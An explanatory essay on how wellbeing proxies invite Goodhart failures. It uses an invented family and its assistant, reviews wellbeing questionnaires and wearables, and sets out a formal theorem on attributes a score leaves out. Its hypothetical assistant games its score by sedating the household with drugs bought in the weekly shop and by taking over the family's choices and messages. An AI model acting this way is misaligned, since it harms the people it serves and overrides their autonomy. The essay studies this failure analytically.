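# Measurable proxies for household wellbeing and why they admit bad states that score well

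## From a vague goal to a score that can be pursued

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that cannot be measured. Schools that want academic success count graduations, and hospitals that want good care count readmissions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls such goals latent constructs, because nobody can observe them directly in data, and calls the gap between a goal and its proxy "proxy-construct mismatch".

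Household wellbeing is a vague goal. People can usually tell whether their own household is doing well, but nobody can write down in full what that consists of. A machine or institution needs a number to stand for wellbeing before it can pursue it. Once it chooses its actions to improve that number, the household may end up in a condition that scores well but that its members would hate.

### One household and its assistant

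Ruth and Owen are an invented couple who live with their fifteen-year-old daughter, Kit. A software assistant, also invented, plans their time, orders their shopping, sets their heating and handles their messages. Such arrangements are no longer unusual. Lilly (2026), in *Google Gives Families Their Own AI Agent To Manage Daily Chaos*, reported that Google had opened an experimental agent to households of up to six people, and Axios' *AI moves into family life* cites a survey in which 81% of parents had used AI for parenting tasks.

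The family asks the assistant to help them do well as a household. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, set out a procedure for turning a request like this into something software can work on. Their running example is a car journey. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters, which shows that "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saving time. Time can be measured as the length of the trip in seconds, but passenger discomfort has no obvious measure, so the designer uses a satisfaction rating instead. The designer then picks a workable subset of the measures and finds weights for them by asking people which of two hypothetical journeys they would prefer.

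For Ruth, Owen and Kit, getting from a wish to an action takes five steps, and each way their household can score well while doing badly starts at one of those steps.

1. The wish is "we want to do well as a household".
2. The wish breaks up into attributes, features of the world that matter to the goal whether or not anyone measures them. The family names health, calm and contentment with how they live. On another evening they might have added Kit's time with her friends, or being able to speak frankly at dinner. A score that leaves out at least one attribute that matters is a subset proxy, the case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study.
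3. Each chosen attribute gets indicators, which are single measurements. Health comes from the sleep and activity readings of a watch (some researchers would reward AI agents with health readings directly). Calm comes from the watch's stress score and from a kitchen speaker that counts raised voices. Satisfaction is the answer each person gives to a question on Sunday. An indicator can miss much of the attribute it is named after, and some actions move the reading while the attribute stays where it was.
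4. A formula combines the indicators. Here each of the three parts runs from 0 to 100 and the score is their sum, so the maximum is 300. Adding them up looks neutral, but it means that one point of calm makes good the loss of one point of health. If those exchange rates are wrong, a score can include every attribute that matters and still go astray; that is a trade-off proxy.
5. The assistant estimates the score for each plan it could carry out and takes the highest. A plan can come out on top because it is good, or because the estimate happens to be too generous.

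Shi and Knox assume at the third step that some set of measurable variables captures each objective. Where none does, they suggest breaking the objective into more concrete parts or redefining it. That may be sensible advice for a car journey, but it is risky in a household, because speaking frankly at dinner matters just as much when no sensor measures it.

### States, true value and pressure

A state *s* is one complete way the household could be, including how long each person slept, what is in the fridge, and what Kit thinks of her father but has decided not to tell him. V(*s*), the true goal, is how good that state is by the standard of the people concerned. M(*s*) is the score the state receives. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the same two functions. They imagine a "regulator" who cannot act on the goal itself and admits only states whose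 score reaches some threshold *c*.

A state *s* is a bad high-scoring state if its score M(*s*) is at least the threshold *c* but its value V(*s*) is below some level *b*. For this household, let *c* be 240, a score the family would consider a success, and let *b* be the value of an ordinary week. Both levels are a matter of choice, but two examples meet the definition under any reasonable choice.

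In the first, the assistant has added a strong sleep aid to the weekly shop, turned up the heating and emptied the calendar. Everyone is drowsy, so pulses are slow, nobody raises their voice, and on Sunday all three people give the week a high mark. The scores are 70 for health, 97 for calm and 90 for satisfaction, for a total of 257.

The other household is awake. Kit has learned that complaining leads to a long family meeting and several days of Owen's bad temper, and Ruth has learned much the same. Nobody dares to disagree, so the speaker counts no arguments, and everyone gives high ratings because the others can see them. The scores are 72 for health, 88 for calm and 92 for satisfaction, a total of 252. A good week, in which Kit argues about her curfew and gets a hearing, might reach only 226 because the argument lowers the calm score.

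Whether the household ever reaches such a state depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the assistant selects its actions for a high score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) formalises this pressure as an optimiser of power *k* that shifts the initial probability of each state. At *k* = 0 the probabilities stay the same. As *k* grows, the expected score never falls, and in the limit all the probability is on states whose scores are arbitrarily close to the maximum. One of the paper's examples, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the probability of each state by e^(*k*·M(*s*)) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

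This is easy to compute for the household. Suppose that without any pressure 80% of weeks are ordinary (M = 190, V = 60), 19.5% are good (M = 226, V = 85), 0.4% are silent (M = 252, V = 25) and 0.1% are sedated (M = 257, V = 15). The values of V, on a scale from 0 to 100, are stipulated because nobody could observe them directly in real life.

| Power *k* | Good weeks | Silent or sedated weeks | Average M | Average V |
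|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.5% | 197 | 64.7 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 6% | 214 | 72.0 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 26% | 230 | 66.8 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 86% | 250 | 29.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 257 | 15.3 |

The average score improves in every row. True value also improves at first, because good weeks are fairly common and score better than ordinary ones, so a little pressure mostly produces more of them. True value then collapses as sedation goes from one week in a thousand to almost every week, because it scores five points better than silence. Someone who watched only the average score would not notice the collapse.

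Real assistants seldom work from a sum this simple. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards, and changes so as to collect more reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines the agent's policy, its rule for acting, as the probability of each action in each situation. Asking a person to reward every action would be impractical, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements, usually from comparisons between pairs of responses. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how the reward model learns to agree with people's comparisons and how its output then trains the assistant. Ruth, for example, might choose between two draft plans for a Saturday a few thousand times. M would then be her predicted approval, a proxy two steps removed from the family's wellbeing, since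 the predictions stand in for her choices and her choices stand in for that wellbeing.

### Goodhart's law

The worry about such scores predates the machines. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by monetary targets. Each chose the measure of the money supply that had most steadily tracked national income, and therefore inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". A first-person account, evidently Goodhart's own, reposted on a central-banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on some limited observation, without deeper analysis.

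The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes at about the same time, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he was arguably first. Campbell held that the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his cases, a schools experiment in Texarkana, teaching contractors who were paid by their pupils' gains on a test taught them the answers.

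The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it through Keith Hoskin's 1996 reformulation to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* quotes her: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Taken literally, the law is about the measure. If the assistant gets everyone to bed on time, sleep readings will bunch near the top and will no longer differ enough to separate a good week from a poor one, but the household will still be better off. The law also leaves open what causes the damage. Manheim and Garrabrant, building on an earlier list by Garrabrant, distinguish four mechanisms.

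Regressional Goodhart is the simplest kind. If the score equals true value plus random error, choosing the highest score also selects for error. The assistant tries forty weekly timetables and keeps the one that scored highest, which happened to be used in the week Kit's best friend came to stay. That timetable may well be better than average, but its true value is probably lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant say that only an exact measure avoids this.

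In extremal Goodhart, pursuing a score takes the household outside the range where anyone had checked that the score tracks wellbeing. In the family's records, people sleep six to nine hours a night, and longer sleep goes with better days. But a twelve-hour night, outside that range, usually means that somebody is ill or has taken a sedative.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises the proxy without improving the goal. Suppose people give higher ratings after a pleasant meal, so the assistant moves the Sunday question to when the takeaway arrives. Ratings go up, but the weeks are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises students' marks by altering them.

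Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own aims. Ruth and Owen promise Kit more pocket money when the household score is high, and from then on Kit answers 100 every Sunday. When the incentive itself creates the problem, as it does here, this is called the "cobra effect", after a story in which a bounty on cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

The four often occur together. The sedated household combines an extreme reading with a drug that acts on the pulse directly.

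### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who invokes Goodhart's law against a score may be claiming any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the proxy is imperfect, meaning that M and V rank at least one pair of states differently. This is true of almost any score a family could use, and is nearly harmless by itself. For example, a score is imperfect if it ranks the second-best holiday above the best one.

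The claim that the proxy has a bad high-scoring state is stronger. One convincing example, such as the silent household, is enough to prove it. Determining whether every proxy of some general type must have such a state requires theorems, which depend heavily on what counts as a proxy.

The strongest claim is that pursuing the score will take the household to that state. Inspecting the score cannot establish this, because the outcome also depends on what the assistant can do and how strongly it selects for high scores. If the assistant cannot buy medicines, and a change in how the family handles complaints and ratings has made the silent weeks impossible too, both kinds of week drop out of the example. The score is unchanged, but increasing selection pressure now moves average V towards 85, the best value available. Cross and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a starting distribution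 that gives every state some probability. That assumption seems reasonable for an agent that can rearrange the world, but much less so for software that controls a grocery budget and a thermostat.

The amount of pressure also matters, as the table suggests. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that, in the same model, an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can use a suitable proxy to improve on the existing state of affairs.

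Proxy failure means that pursuing the proxy leaves true value lower, either than it was at the start or only than the best possible. At *k* = 0.1 the household averages 66.8, which is far short of 85 but slightly above the 64.7 it had without any pressure. At *k* = 0.2 it is worse off by both standards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that theoretical work often compares an agent with the optimum, which doesn't distinguish a disappointing agent from a harmful one. Their threshold for harm is the value people would get with no agent. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below that threshold, so they add a second, usually much lower one, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. They measure catastrophe by how far an agent moves outcomes from the first threshold towards the second.

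## What health, stress and satisfaction indicators measure and what they miss

The family's score is based on watch readings, a count of raised voices and a Sunday rating. Whether those are the right things to record depends on what wellbeing is, which philosophers disagree about. In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit sorted their theories into three groups, and most later writers have kept his division.

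### Three accounts of wellbeing

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. A hedonist would want to track the moods of Ruth, Owen and Kit, preferably several times a day, and would judge the sedated week by how the drug feels. Drowsy calm may be slightly better than an ordinary week of headaches and lost keys, and much worse than a week with some fun. But if the assistant found a drug that produced steady bliss, a consistent hedonist would have to call that a success. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience while they floated in a tank. Many philosophers concluded from this thought experiment that feelings cannot be all that matters.

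On the desire account, a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. Ruth wants to finish her nursing course and Kit wants to see her friends, and neither happens while they doze, so the sedated week is bad. But the drug may also dull their wants, and someone who wants only to lie down gets what they want by lying down. Many desire theorists therefore count what people would want if they were clear-headed and well informed, which no instrument records. Satisfaction questionnaires are the usual substitute, but they can overstate or understate how far people's desires are met, because people may not know whether they have got what they wanted.

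Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health, knowledge, friendship and freedom, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On this view, the sedated week is bad however it feels. The natural indicators are physiological readings, school attendance and hours spent with friends. It is hard to decide who should write the list, since a family can reasonably reject one written by a stranger.

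Official statistics mix the hedonist, desire and objective-list accounts of wellbeing. The OECD's measurement guidelines (2025) divide subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia. Affect means feelings, which are what a hedonist cares about. Life evaluation is a person's overall judgement of their life and comes closest to the desire account. Eudaimonia includes meaning and purpose, which often appear on objective lists, but a survey records only the respondent's opinion of them.

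### The WHO-5, scored in full

The WHO-5 is a questionnaire with five statements about the past two weeks. Researchers have translated it into more than 30 languages, according to the review *The WHO-5 Well-Being Index* (2015). Respondents mark each statement from 0, "at no time", to 5, "all of the time". The score is the sum of the five answers multiplied by four, so it ranges from 0 to 100 (WHO, 2024). A score below 50 suggests poor mental wellbeing and is a reason to look further.

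Ruth might honestly give these answers after two weeks of each kind. In the silent two weeks, she still likes her job and sleeps well, but she is careful about what she mentions at home.

| Statement | Good | Silent | Sedated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| "I have felt calm and relaxed" | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| "I have felt active and vigorous" | 4 | 4 | 1 |
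| "I woke up feeling fresh and rested" | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| "My daily life has been filled with things that interest me" | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | 18 | 17 | 13 |
| Score (sum × 4) | 72 | 68 | 52 |

The WHO-5 detects sedation better than the family's own score does, because two of its statements concern activity and interest. But the sedated household still scores 52, which is above the cut-off. The WHO-5 barely separates the silent household from the good one. The silent household scores four points lower, the equivalent of one step on one statement. None of the five statements mentions another person.

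The WHO-5 is an excellent questionnaire by the usual standards. *Psychometric evaluation and updated community norms of the WHO-5 well-being index* (2025) reports on a representative survey of 2,515 people in Germany. Their average score was about 68, the same as Ruth's in the silent fortnight, and Cronbach's alpha was 0.95. Alpha is close to 1 when people who give a high answer to one item tend to give high answers to the others. It measures consistency, so five statements that all fail to detect the same problem can still have a high alpha.

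Checking a score's validity, meaning whether it tracks what it is supposed to track, requires comparing it with other measures. In the German survey, the WHO-5 correlated at −0.64 with a short depression scale, at 0.68 with a quality-of-life scale and at −0.54 with a loneliness scale. These correlations are strong for questionnaires, but squaring −0.54 gives 0.29, so loneliness is associated with only 29% of the variation in WHO-5 scores, and many lonely people score well.

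Doctors also use the WHO-5 to screen for depression. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients* cites a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 83%, meaning the questionnaire catches 93 of every 100 people with depression and clears 83 of every 100 without it. *Validation of the turkish version of the centre for epidemiologic studies depression* scale cites the same sensitivity but a specificity of only 64%. False alarms are the main worry for a clinic, but the seven of every 100 depressed people who pass the screen matter more when an assistant is optimized for a high score.

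Kit's score is harder to interpret than her parents'. ARK's *World Health Organization Well-Being Index (WHO-5)* (2025) reports an average of 46.7 in a 2025 survey of young people, with 53.2 for males and 42.5 for females. The female average is below the WHO's cut-off. A score of 50 would put Kit above the average girl in that survey but far below the average German. Young people may be doing much worse, or they may use the answer scale differently. An OECD paper on child wellbeing points out that the OECD's guidelines were developed primarily for adults.

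### Stress, satisfaction and the ladder

The American psychologist Sheldon Cohen and two colleagues published the Perceived Stress Scale in 1983. The usual version has ten questions about the past month, such as how often difficulties seemed to pile up beyond control. Answers run from 0 for never to 4 for very often. Four questions describe coping and count in reverse, so totals run from 0 to 40 and higher totals mean more perceived stress. The original fourteen questions had an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) between 0.84 and 0.86. Answers two days apart correlated at 0.85 and answers six weeks apart at only 0.55, which is reasonable for something that changes from month to month. The scale doesn't record why someone finds life manageable. Ruth could bring her total close to zero by giving up the nursing course, because most of what could go wrong in her week comes from it.

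Ed Diener and three colleagues published the Satisfaction With Life Scale in 1985. It has five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", and respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. In the original student sample, alpha was 0.87 and the correlation between totals two months apart was 0.82. But people can only judge the life they know about. Owen might score 31 because he doesn't know that Kit plans to leave home as soon as the law allows.

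The life ladder, which Hadley Cantril introduced in 1965, is a single question. Respondents imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them on step 10 and the worst on step 0, and choose the step they are on. Researchers can't calculate alpha for a single question, so they test its reliability by asking it again. For a similar one-item question on life satisfaction, Alan Krueger and David Schkade found a correlation of 0.59 between answers two weeks apart. Respondents also decide for themselves what the best possible life is. If Kit can no longer imagine anyone taking her side at dinner, her best possible life is a modest one, and she may put herself on step 8.

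### What a watch can read

Wearables seem to avoid these problems because they don't rely on self-reports. A typical watch measures the pulse by shining light into the wrist and detects movement with a motion sensor.

A low resting heart rate usually indicates fitness. In 2016, Dongfeng Zhang and colleagues pooled 46 studies covering more than 1.2 million people in total and found a 9% higher risk of death for every additional ten beats per minute. But starvation also slows the heart. If Kit developed anorexia, her resting rate could fall to that of an endurance athlete, and a score that rewards low rates would go up.

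Heart-rate variability measures how much the time between heartbeats varies. One common formula takes the differences between successive gaps, squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root. For example, gaps of 800, 840, 810 and 860 milliseconds differ by 40, 30 and 50, which gives about 41 milliseconds. Fit and relaxed people tend to have higher values, but so do people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke.

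Watches estimate sleep duration from movement and pulse, and they detect stillness more reliably than sleep. If someone lies awake worrying for an hour without moving, the watch can record part of that hour as sleep.

Steps are easy to count, and people who walk more live longer on average. Amanda Paluch and colleagues combined fifteen cohort studies in 2022 and found that the most active quarter of adults had roughly half the death rate of the least active, although illness also stops people walking. A step counter doesn't record where someone is going or why. If Kit wanders around town for two hours after school because she dreads going home, her step count will be high.

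### When the watch and the wearer disagree

Stress is one of the few things that both watches and questionnaires are meant to measure, so one can be checked against the other. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues compared the two among students in the Netherlands in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, part of a Leiden University project to build an early warning system for depression. For 85 days, the students wore a Garmin watch and answered four short surveys a day on their phones. In each survey they rated "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The watch produced a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, using a formula that Garmin has not fully published. The researchers compared each rating with the average watch score over the surrounding half hour. They looked at changes within each person, so the results did not depend on whether some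 students generally report more stress than others.

Students' reported stress was almost unrelated to the watch's score. Among the 730 students with enough data on stress, a rise of one standard deviation in reported stress was associated with a rise of 0.026 standard deviations in the watch's score. The difference between "not at all" and "very much" stressed was about three points out of 100. Scores varied far more by time of day, with evening scores almost 23 points higher than morning ones. For a substantial number of students, the watch's scores were lower at more stressful moments. Siepe and colleagues repeated the analysis with fifteen combinations of time window and delay, and the link was weak in all of them.

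Other watch readings matched self-reports better. A one-point rise in reported sleep quality was associated with about 20 more minutes of recorded sleep (a standardised association of 0.26), even though duration and quality differ and this watch may overestimate duration. The watch's "body battery", a score for remaining energy, was weakly associated with feeling tired (−0.082).

In Universiteit Leiden's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025), Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, explains that stress came out badly partly because a faster heartbeat can come from fear or excitement, and the watch has no access to the context. The word "stress" may also cover two things that often occur separately, a state of the body and a feeling. About 57% of all readings were in the range that Garmin labels as rest, with a cluster at its upper limit of 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that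 the company wanted to avoid telling customers too often that they were stressed.

These results don't establish that the students were right and the watch was wrong. The students answered a single question and mostly reported little stress, which left less variation to detect. The sample was about 80% women, excluded people with moderate or severe depression, and may not resemble a family with a mortgage. The analysis was also exploratory. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, another study from late 2025, came to a similar result: Garmin's stress score followed heart rate and heart-rate variability but was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people felt. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* offers some contrary evidence. Its models, trained on phone and watch data from 195 people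 with depression, predicted the answers of 50 others better than chance on 11 of 15 questions about mood and motivation, though beating chance is a low standard for a measure that will guide a household's decisions.

Ruth, Owen and Kit's calm score includes this kind of reading, but the watch could give nearly the same result for a week of dread as for a week of ease.

### Satisfied patients and their health

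Satisfaction and health can also diverge. Some American government programmes require insurers to publish patients' ratings of their care, and some insurers use the ratings to set doctors' pay. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) examined whether satisfied patients do better. They scored the satisfaction of 51,946 adults in a national survey using five items. Four covered how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time, and the fifth was a rating of all care from 0 to 10. The researchers then compared satisfaction in one year with use of care in the next, and followed 36,428 of the adults for deaths over an average of 3.9 years.

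The most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). They also had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and spent 9% more on prescription drugs. These figures are adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, chronic disease, self-rated health and earlier use of care.

One possible reason is that patients ask for tests and drugs they don't need, doctors agree, and the patients leave satisfied but exposed to a small extra risk. Another is that sick people rely on their doctors and become fond of them. Fenton and colleagues tested the second idea by leaving out everyone with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, and the association strengthened to 44%.

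That link is suggestive, but the study was observational and could adjust only for the illnesses the survey recorded. Risk also did not rise steadily with satisfaction, since the two middle quarters had almost the same risk as the least satisfied. A reanalysis of the same survey, *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, separated deaths that medical care could have prevented from those it could not. The association held for the unpreventable deaths but was not significant for the preventable ones, which fits badly with the idea that patients were dying from pleasing but poor care. Of the five questions, only the one about time spent with the patient had a significant link with death, and doctors may well spend more time with dying patients. More than half of respondents moved to a different quarter within a year,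 so one year's rating is a poor guide to someone's lasting experience.

Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) found in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* that, across the wider literature, better patient experience goes with better clinical outcomes and safer hospitals. So the evidence does not support the headline that satisfaction is dangerous, only the more limited point that a satisfaction rating cannot stand in for health, because the two can diverge in a large population without anybody noticing at the time.

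### An algorithm that raised step counts

Unlike the observational studies above, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of software designed to improve an indicator directly, much as the family's assistant would. Google researchers enrolled 13,463 American users of Fitbit activity trackers and assigned them to four groups for 60 days. One group received no messages. The other three received one message a day from the same library of encouragements to move. The software chose the message and its timing at random for one group, by fixed rules based on an initial survey for another, and with a learning algorithm for the third.

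Each night the algorithm predicted the effect on each user of twelve combinations of theme and delivery time (six themes, two times). With a probability of 70% or 80% it sent the one with the best predicted effect, and otherwise it picked at random to keep learning. Its reward was the user's step count over the next 24 hours compared with their usual count.

The algorithm had a modest effect. After one month, its group had gained 296 more steps a day than the group without messages and 218 more than the group with random messages. By the second month, the advantage over no messages had shrunk to 210 steps, about 4% of the starting average of roughly 5,600, and none of the researchers' four main comparisons was statistically significant. The analysis covered only the 7,711 enrolled people who had an eligible starting step count and enough data in every month.

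The trial did not measure blood pressure, fitness, illness or sleep. Lee and colleagues argue that 200 to 300 extra steps a day could improve health if people kept them up, and cite studies in which people who walk more have less disease. That is plausible, but it is inferred from studies of other people, and the two-month trial was too short to test it. Someone who took 210 more steps a day but was otherwise unchanged would count as a full success for the algorithm.

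The exit survey also gives reason to be cautious about ratings. Among respondents in the group that received no messages, 10.8% still gave a favourable rating to how relevant and well customised the messages were.

### Adaptation and shifting standards

People get used to things. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and two colleagues asked 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22 to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, barely above the comparison group's 3.82. The accident victims averaged 2.96, which was lower but still above the middle of the scale. The samples were small and the researchers had no ratings from before the events, so the study cannot show how far anyone had adapted.

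A score can recover through two processes. In adaptation, the person feels better although conditions stay bad. In a shifting standard, which health researchers call response shift, the person feels the same but reports a higher number because their idea of a 7 has changed. Adaptation should count as a real gain for a hedonist but not for an objective-list theorist. A shifting standard is not a gain on either view, and it makes the later score incomparable with the earlier one.

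Suppose Kit rates her home life at 4 in January, when she first learns to keep quiet, and at 7 in June. A researcher can check whether her standard has changed by asking her in June to rate January again. If she now gives January a 6, her life has improved by one point by her present standard, and the other two points come from the change of standard. This check can mislead if she remembers January as better than it was. It also cannot detect adaptation, because if she has truly stopped minding, she will report that accurately.

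The economist Amartya Sen thought that measures relying on people's own reports have a serious flaw, because people who are badly off may report that they are well. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows in that society were generally among the most deprived, and Sen thought they had learned to expect little and to regard their condition as normal.

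This is a particular danger in a household with an assistant, because the assistant treats any rise in the ratings as improvement. Even if it does nothing about the silence at dinner, the ratings may well recover within a few months.

### Why statisticians still trust them

Despite these gaps, close to 90% of member states collect data on life satisfaction, according to the OECD, whose updated guidelines recommend a short core of three measures. In an earlier paper, the OECD described measures of subjective wellbeing as increasingly robust but noted that countries still differ in how they ask about feelings and purpose.

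Self-reports of health, stress and satisfaction are useful because they are cheap to collect and predict important outcomes. Fenton and colleagues note that patients' ratings of their own health, from excellent to poor, on a single question predict both death and the use of medical care. Most people with depression have low WHO-5 scores. Self-reports also capture things no sensor can, such as whether Ruth finds her days interesting. Respondents to a national survey usually have no reason to distort their answers, because nobody will change their thermostat or pocket money based on what they say.

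A large sample also makes the average more precise. In the German survey, individual WHO-5 scores had a standard deviation of 23 points. With 2,515 respondents, the sampling error of the average is 23/√2515, or less than half a point, so a fall of three points between two surveys of that size would be worth investigating. A single person's score is much less precise. *Sense of coherence, mental well-being* cites a retest reliability of 0.81 for the WHO-5, and the standard formula, 23 × √(1 − 0.81), then gives a typical error of ten points, which is more than the four points between Ruth's good fortnight and her silent one.

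## What happens to the things a score leaves out

The family's score includes calm but not autonomy, meaning how far Ruth, Owen and Kit make their own decisions. This gap does little harm while the score is only used to describe the household. Once the assistant tries to raise the score, it can do so by reducing their autonomy. If it plans Kit's afternoons and answers Owen's messages for him, the family has less to argue about, so calm rises and no part of the score falls.

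In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a system optimising only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. He compared this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

### The same problem with human workers

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of worse quality. Even if it can check quality, workers may neglect the machines they share. They also discussed the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills in the tests.

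In the main version of their model, paying more attention to one duty leaves less for the others, so rewarding one duty works like penalizing the rest. The harder it is to measure one duty, the weaker the rewards should be for the duties that compete with it. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer has a good measure of output and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. By the same reasoning, a family might do better with an assistant that ignores calm than with one that pursues only calm.

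*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this analysis to AI models and argues that the problem grows as they gain tools. It assumes that the number of things that can go well or badly grows with the number of combinations of tools, while each new tool adds at most a fixed amount of checking. The family's assistant has four tools (calendar, shopping, heating and messages), which make 11 combinations of two or more, while ten tools would make 1,013. If so, a score can cover a smaller and smaller share of what matters as tools are added, and that share approaches zero. The assumption is probably too pessimistic for a household, since the heating and the shopping list, for example, have little to do with each other.

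### A model of the left-out attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a formal version of Russell's warning. In their model, a state *s* is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about, and higher numbers are better. Each attribute has a lower bound, the worst level it can reach.

A cost function C(*s*) represents limited resources such as time, money and attention. A state *s* is feasible only if C(*s*) is at most 0 and every attribute is at or above its lower bound. C is continuous, so small changes in the state make small changes in C. It is also strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising any attribute always uses resources. Once the resources run out, one attribute can rise only if another falls.

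True value V is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The score M is a subset proxy, which means it includes only some of the attributes and is continuous and strictly increasing in those. (A proxy can also fail when it includes every attribute, as Cross and colleagues show.) The assistant starts in some state and moves through feasible states, by any route, until the score approaches its highest feasible level.

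According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, if this process settles at a state *s*, every attribute the score leaves out is at its lower bound in *s*. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the process has settled at *s*, where the score is as high as it can be, but some left-out attribute *i* is still above its lower bound.

1. Lower attribute *i* by a small amount ε that keeps it above its bound. The score does not change, because it does not depend on *i*. The cost falls, because C is strictly increasing, so C is now below 0 and some resources are free.
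2. Raise an attribute *j* that the score does include by a small amount δ. Because C is continuous, a small enough δ keeps the cost at or below 0, so the new state is feasible.
3. The score is strictly increasing in *j*, so M(*s* − ε**e**ᵢ + δ**e**ⱼ) > M(*s*), where **e**ᵢ and **e**ⱼ each stand for one unit of the attribute. The new state is feasible and scores higher than *s*, which contradicts the assumption that *s* had the highest score.

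The proof does not assume that the assistant is malicious or makes a mistake. It also holds however little *j* the assistant gets in exchange for *i*, so giving up a great deal of autonomy for a tiny gain in calm still raises the score.

Whether the final state is bad depends on how much the left-out attributes matter and where the household started. The theorem does not prove that it is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and note that the final state may even be the best one.

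### Calm and autonomy

Let *x* be the household's calm, which the score includes, and *y* its autonomy, which the score leaves out. Neither can fall below 0. The household's limited time and attention allow only states with *x*² + *y*² ≤ 100, and true value is V = *x* + *y*. Within that limit, V is highest, at about 14.14, when *x* and *y* are both about 7.07.

The household starts at (6, 6), so V is 12. Since 6² + 6² is only 72, the household is wasting some resources. The assistant can fix calendar clashes and order milk before it runs out, which raises calm to 8 without reducing anyone's autonomy. V is then 14, nearly the best possible.

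After that, the assistant can increase calm only by reducing autonomy. It starts choosing Kit's activities and declining invitations that might cause a row. Along the edge of the feasible region, a small gain in calm reduces autonomy by *x*/*y* times that gain.

| Calm *x* | Autonomy *y* | V | Autonomy lost per unit of extra calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 12 | none |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 | 2.1 |
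| 9.5 | 3.1 | 12.6 | 3.0 |
| 9.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | – |

The score improves in every row. V drops back to its starting level of 12 when calm reaches 6 + √14, or about 9.74. As calm rises by the final 0.26 points, the family loses its remaining 2.26 points of autonomy, and V falls to 10.

Suppose the household starts at (4, 4) instead, with a V of 8. The assistant still ends at (10, 0), but this time V rises by 2, to 10. The family has lost all its autonomy but is still better off than before, because it started out badly off. It could have done much better along the way, since calm can rise to 9.17 with autonomy still at 4, giving a V of 13.17.

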